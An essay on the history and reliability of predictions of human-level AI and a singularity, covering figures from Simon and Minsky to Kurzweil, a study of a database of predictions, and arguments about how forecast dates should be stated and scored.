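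Most famous predictions of human-level AI came from individuals, and many of the early ones failed badly. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) begins its case studies with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organizers thought a carefully chosen group could make significant progress on machine intelligence in one summer.

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1965, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. However, Simon did not believe in a singularity. As Nordhaus points out, he expected computers to bring only a steady rise in productivity, which is hard to reconcile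 with his 1965 prediction.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

These quotations have given AI researchers a reputation for wild optimism that most didn't deserve. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. People remember bold predictions like Minsky's better than cautious survey answers.

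Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not ended, but his estimate of about thirty years, or around 2023, was too early by at least a few years.

### Kurzweil and Allen

Ray Kurzweil's predictions of human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045 cannot be checked yet either. The later date depends on a threshold he chose. He calculated that by 2045 the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He could reasonably have chosen a thousand times instead. At the rate of progress he projected, that would have put the singularity around 2030, with no change in his view of what would happen.

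Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known objection to Kurzweil in MIT's *Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that a human-level machine needs the right software as well as faster computers, and that nobody could write that software without a deep scientific understanding of how the brain thinks. They used the term "complexity brake" for their claim that this understanding gets harder to extend as it grows, because each discovery about the brain reveals more detail to explain. They also objected that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, his claim that technology speeds up in a predictable way, is not a law of nature and could stop holding.

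Kurzweil made three main points in reply:

- Software was improving as well as hardware. One production-planning problem took a computer 43 million times less time in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the other 43,000.
- The brain's basic design can't be endlessly complicated, because it has to fit in the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after removing repetition.
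- A trend can be predictable even when the events that make it up are not. Physicists can't predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but they can predict the pressure of the gas very well.

Kurzweil and his critics Allen and Greaves all assumed that builders would have to learn how the brain works. The makers of language models mostly didn't, so the obstacle Allen and Greaves described applied to an approach the industry never took. Kurzweil was wrong about the approach too, but his date for human-level AI, which many people thought absurd in 2005, now looks reasonable.

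Progress stayed near Kurzweil's schedule even though it came from an unexpected direction. His admirers can take this as support for his comparison with a gas, while skeptics can attribute it to luck. One forecast isn't enough to decide between them, and von Foerster's formula also looked impressive a few years before it failed.

### Ninety-five predictions

A larger sample should be more informative than a few famous cases. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year given a 50% chance. Where someone had predicted only something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used the date unchanged.

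Armstrong and Sotala found that the predictions contradicted one another, often differing by fifty years. They also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. This seems unfair, because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate life expectancy fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, held up better, because 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

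Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts did no better than anyone else, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, so Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

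Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by what each person did for a living.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, though there are few predictions in each. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AGI within 10 to 25 years. You would expect this difference if optimists are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts considers this tendency one of only two substantial biases in such predictions. The other is that early dates are more likely to be published. AI Impacts concludes that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

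The corrected study shows that the predictions disagree too much for any single one to deserve much confidence, but it doesn't show that expertise is useless. "About twenty years away" is also not always a foolish answer. People who gave it in 1970 were wrong, but those who gave it in 2010 meant about 2030, a date few people would now dismiss.

### Predictions that came too late

Since about 2014, many forecasts have predicted advances later than they came. That year Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a machine might take another ten years to beat the top human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in less than two.

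Forecasters have underestimated AI progress most clearly in mathematics. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems for high school students. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best model scored 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025.

The next test was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly disagreed about the chance that an AI would achieve this by the end of 2025. Christiano put it at 8%, and Yudkowsky said only that it was more than 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. AI then began to solve the famous open problems, 28 years earlier than AI researchers had estimated in their most recent survey.

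Simon predicted that a computer would prove an important theorem by 1967, and he was wrong by more than half a century. The researchers of 2024 had far better information, including knowledge of Simon's mistake, but they expected progress to be slower than it was. Perhaps some of them were too cautious because earlier optimists about AI had been embarrassed.

### Predicting ideas nobody has had

Some critics think that no amount of data or care could make such dates reliable. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting the wheel. To say what a wheel is, that person would have to describe a hub and spokes, and so would have invented it. If human-level AI needs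 an idea that nobody has had, its date seems just as unpredictable.

The argument holds for the content of an idea, but it doesn't rule out knowing something about the timing. A patent office can forecast how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what anyone will invent.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that human-level AI needs no new ideas, in which case it will arrive within five years. She thinks there is a 40% chance that one idea is missing and a 30% chance that three are, and that each takes an average of five years to find, one after another. Ignoring any further time for engineering, this gives a 58% chance of human-level AI within five years, 74% within ten and 92% within twenty. Her probabilities may be bad, but even though she hasn't described any of the ideas, critics can dispute specific assumptions, such as the number of missing ideas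 or the time each will take.

Armstrong and Sotala make a related distinction between grind and insight. Grind is work that needs only effort and money, and people are fairly good at predicting it. Video games, for example, usually come out late but not absurdly late. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2012 they suggested that the problem's age was a sign that a proof wasn't near, but the hypothesis was proved fourteen years later.

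That was a reasonable guess from the historical rate, so the case shows the weakness in this reply to Popper. A forecaster who relied on the previous three decades would have expected at most one of the 100 most-discussed open problems to be solved in half a year, but 32 were solved this year. A rate of discovery is predictable only while the process that produces the discoveries stays the same, and a singularity by definition changes that process.

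### Practice without feedback

Psychologists who study expert judgment find that quick feedback is one of the main things that make experts reliable. Weather forecasters, for example, find out every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right. Experts also do better on tasks that repeat and that they can analyze objectively. Armstrong and Sotala checked the prediction of human-level AI against a list of these conditions and found that it met almost none of them. The arrival of human-level AI is a unique event, and most people who predicted it in the twentieth century never learned how wrong they were.

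Waiting to see when human-level AI arrives is a slow way to test forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 20% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 5%. If it has not arrived after five years, the odds that the second forecaster is right rather than the first rise by a factor of only 2.4.

Short-range questions distinguish between forecasters faster. Suppose the same two people also forecast twenty milestones for next year, such as benchmark scores or company revenues, and one gives each milestone a 70% chance while the other gives each 50%. If 14 of them happen, the odds in favor of the first forecaster rise by a factor of about five. Several groups now run forecasts like this, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2012.

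But a good short-range record isn't enough by itself. Von Foerster's formula would have scored very well in 1970, 1980 and 1990, even though it led to an impossible result. People who expect human-level AI soon and people who expect it late can also agree about next year's milestones, as Epoch AI found with its forecasts for 2025. The most useful short-range questions are therefore those on which the two sides disagree, such as how much of an AI company's research will need no human help by next December.

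### An endpoint nobody has defined

Forecasts of "the singularity" cannot be scored, because there is no agreed way to tell whether it has happened. In January 2031, Vinge's defenders could argue that it arrived on time in July 2026, when Sam Altman announced it, while Vinge's critics could argue that it never came.

This objection holds for any date given for "the singularity" without further explanation, including most of the famous ones. Forecasters can avoid it by predicting something that people can check, such as Nordhaus's 20% economic growth, or a company that would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Each covers only part of what people mean by "singularity", so it helps to forecast several and publish the results separately. If AI research speeds up tenfold while the economy grows by 4%, both facts are worth knowing, and arguing about which is the real singularity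 would add nothing.

Infinity is a particularly bad endpoint for a forecast because no one could observe it. Anyone who publishes a hyperbolic curve could instead state what it implies for the next five years, so that people can find out early if it is wrong.

### Dates that move too easily

Small changes to a forecast's assumptions can move the predicted date by years. This problem affects both forecasts based on the length of tasks AI can do and those based on surveys of researchers, and it gets worse when growth accelerates.

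*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies the date of a singularity using a mathematical model of the feedback loop in AI research. It starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months for AI capability. There are several reasonable ways to put that figure into the formula, and depending on the choice, capability becomes infinite after 11.5, 16.7 or 19 months. Li and colleagues stress that these results are only illustrations, but anyone who uses such a formula has to make the same choice.

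Their main results concern the effect of chance on the date. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each one makes the next likely to come sooner. If each improvement doubles AI's capability, then with the values they use, even a forecaster who knew every input exactly would typically be wrong by about 37% of the time remaining. That is nearly four years either way when the explosion is ten years away on average, and about four months when it is one year away.

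It would also be hard to tell that an explosion had begun. Suppose each improvement adds 10% to capability, and an observer sees every improvement and knows how fast they came at the start. She would need to see about 29 of them to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% risk of error. By then AI would be 16 times as capable as at the start, and on average two-thirds of the time before the explosion would have passed. Real observers would need longer, because they see product launches and press releases rather than a complete list of improvements.

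Forecasting can still be useful, but a forecast should give several possible dates instead of a single year. A forecaster can vary each input over its plausible range and publish all the resulting dates. If those dates run from 2028 to 2060, the model doesn't justify certainty that a singularity will happen in 2030, or that it won't happen before 2050. The results also show which input is worth measuring more accurately.

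The average date can be a poor summary. Li and colleagues prove that if returns to research might be only just high enough for an explosion, the average wait is infinite, even when an explosion is certain to happen eventually. A few cases with enormous delays outweigh all the others in the average. Medians and probabilities for particular years don't have this problem.

### Who gains from a date

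Forecasters often have something to gain from their predictions. Saying that human-level AI is two years away may help an executive raise money or a safety organization get attention. A skeptic can build a career on skepticism, and a professor whose field AI might make obsolete has a reason to hope that it won't. Everyone also has an incentive to avoid embarrassment, which for most of AI's history meant avoiding early dates.

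Armstrong and Sotala suggest judging a non-expert's prediction by asking whether you would find it more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If the answer changes, you are judging the author instead of the argument. This works less well when the evidence is secret, as it often is at AI companies, because you must then rely mostly on the author's word.

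Track records also help. Company leaders have recently forecast AI progress better than superforecasters, who had much less money at stake, so anyone who ignored the leaders because of their financial interest would have made worse forecasts.

### Wide is not the same as late

Doubts about these dates don't imply that human-level AI, or a singularity, must be a long way off, though people who distrust the dates often say so. Knowing that it is distant would also require an estimate of the date.

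Suppose two forecasters both give a median of ten years from now. The first is confident and puts an 80% chance on a range of about 8 to 13 years. The second has studied the record of such forecasts and spreads the same 80% over 2.5 to 40 years. The first gives almost no chance that the event will happen within three years, while the second gives about a 13% chance of that and about a 15% chance that it will take more than thirty years. Greater uncertainty makes both very early and very late dates more likely, so using it only to move the date later requires separate evidence.

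Past forecasting errors support a wide range of dates. Simon and Minsky's predictions were decades too early, while the mathematics forecasts of the 2020s were years or decades too late, so whether a new forecast should be moved later or earlier depends on which group is used to correct it. The recent errors deserve more weight because they involved systems much like today's, but most of them concern mathematics and computing, which makes them weaker evidence about how quickly AI will transform the rest of the economy.

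A wide range is still useful, because many decisions don't need an exact probability. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage if AI takes over AI research within three years, and would otherwise be wasted. The spending is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%, so a forecaster who says 10% and one who says 60% should both recommend it. If the preparations cost $6 billion, the threshold rises to 30%, which falls between the two forecasts, and then it is worth paying for better ones.

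Even if the government declares the date unknowable, it must still decide whether to fund the $1 billion plan. If it rejects the plan because nobody can predict such things, it is acting as if the chance were below 5%.
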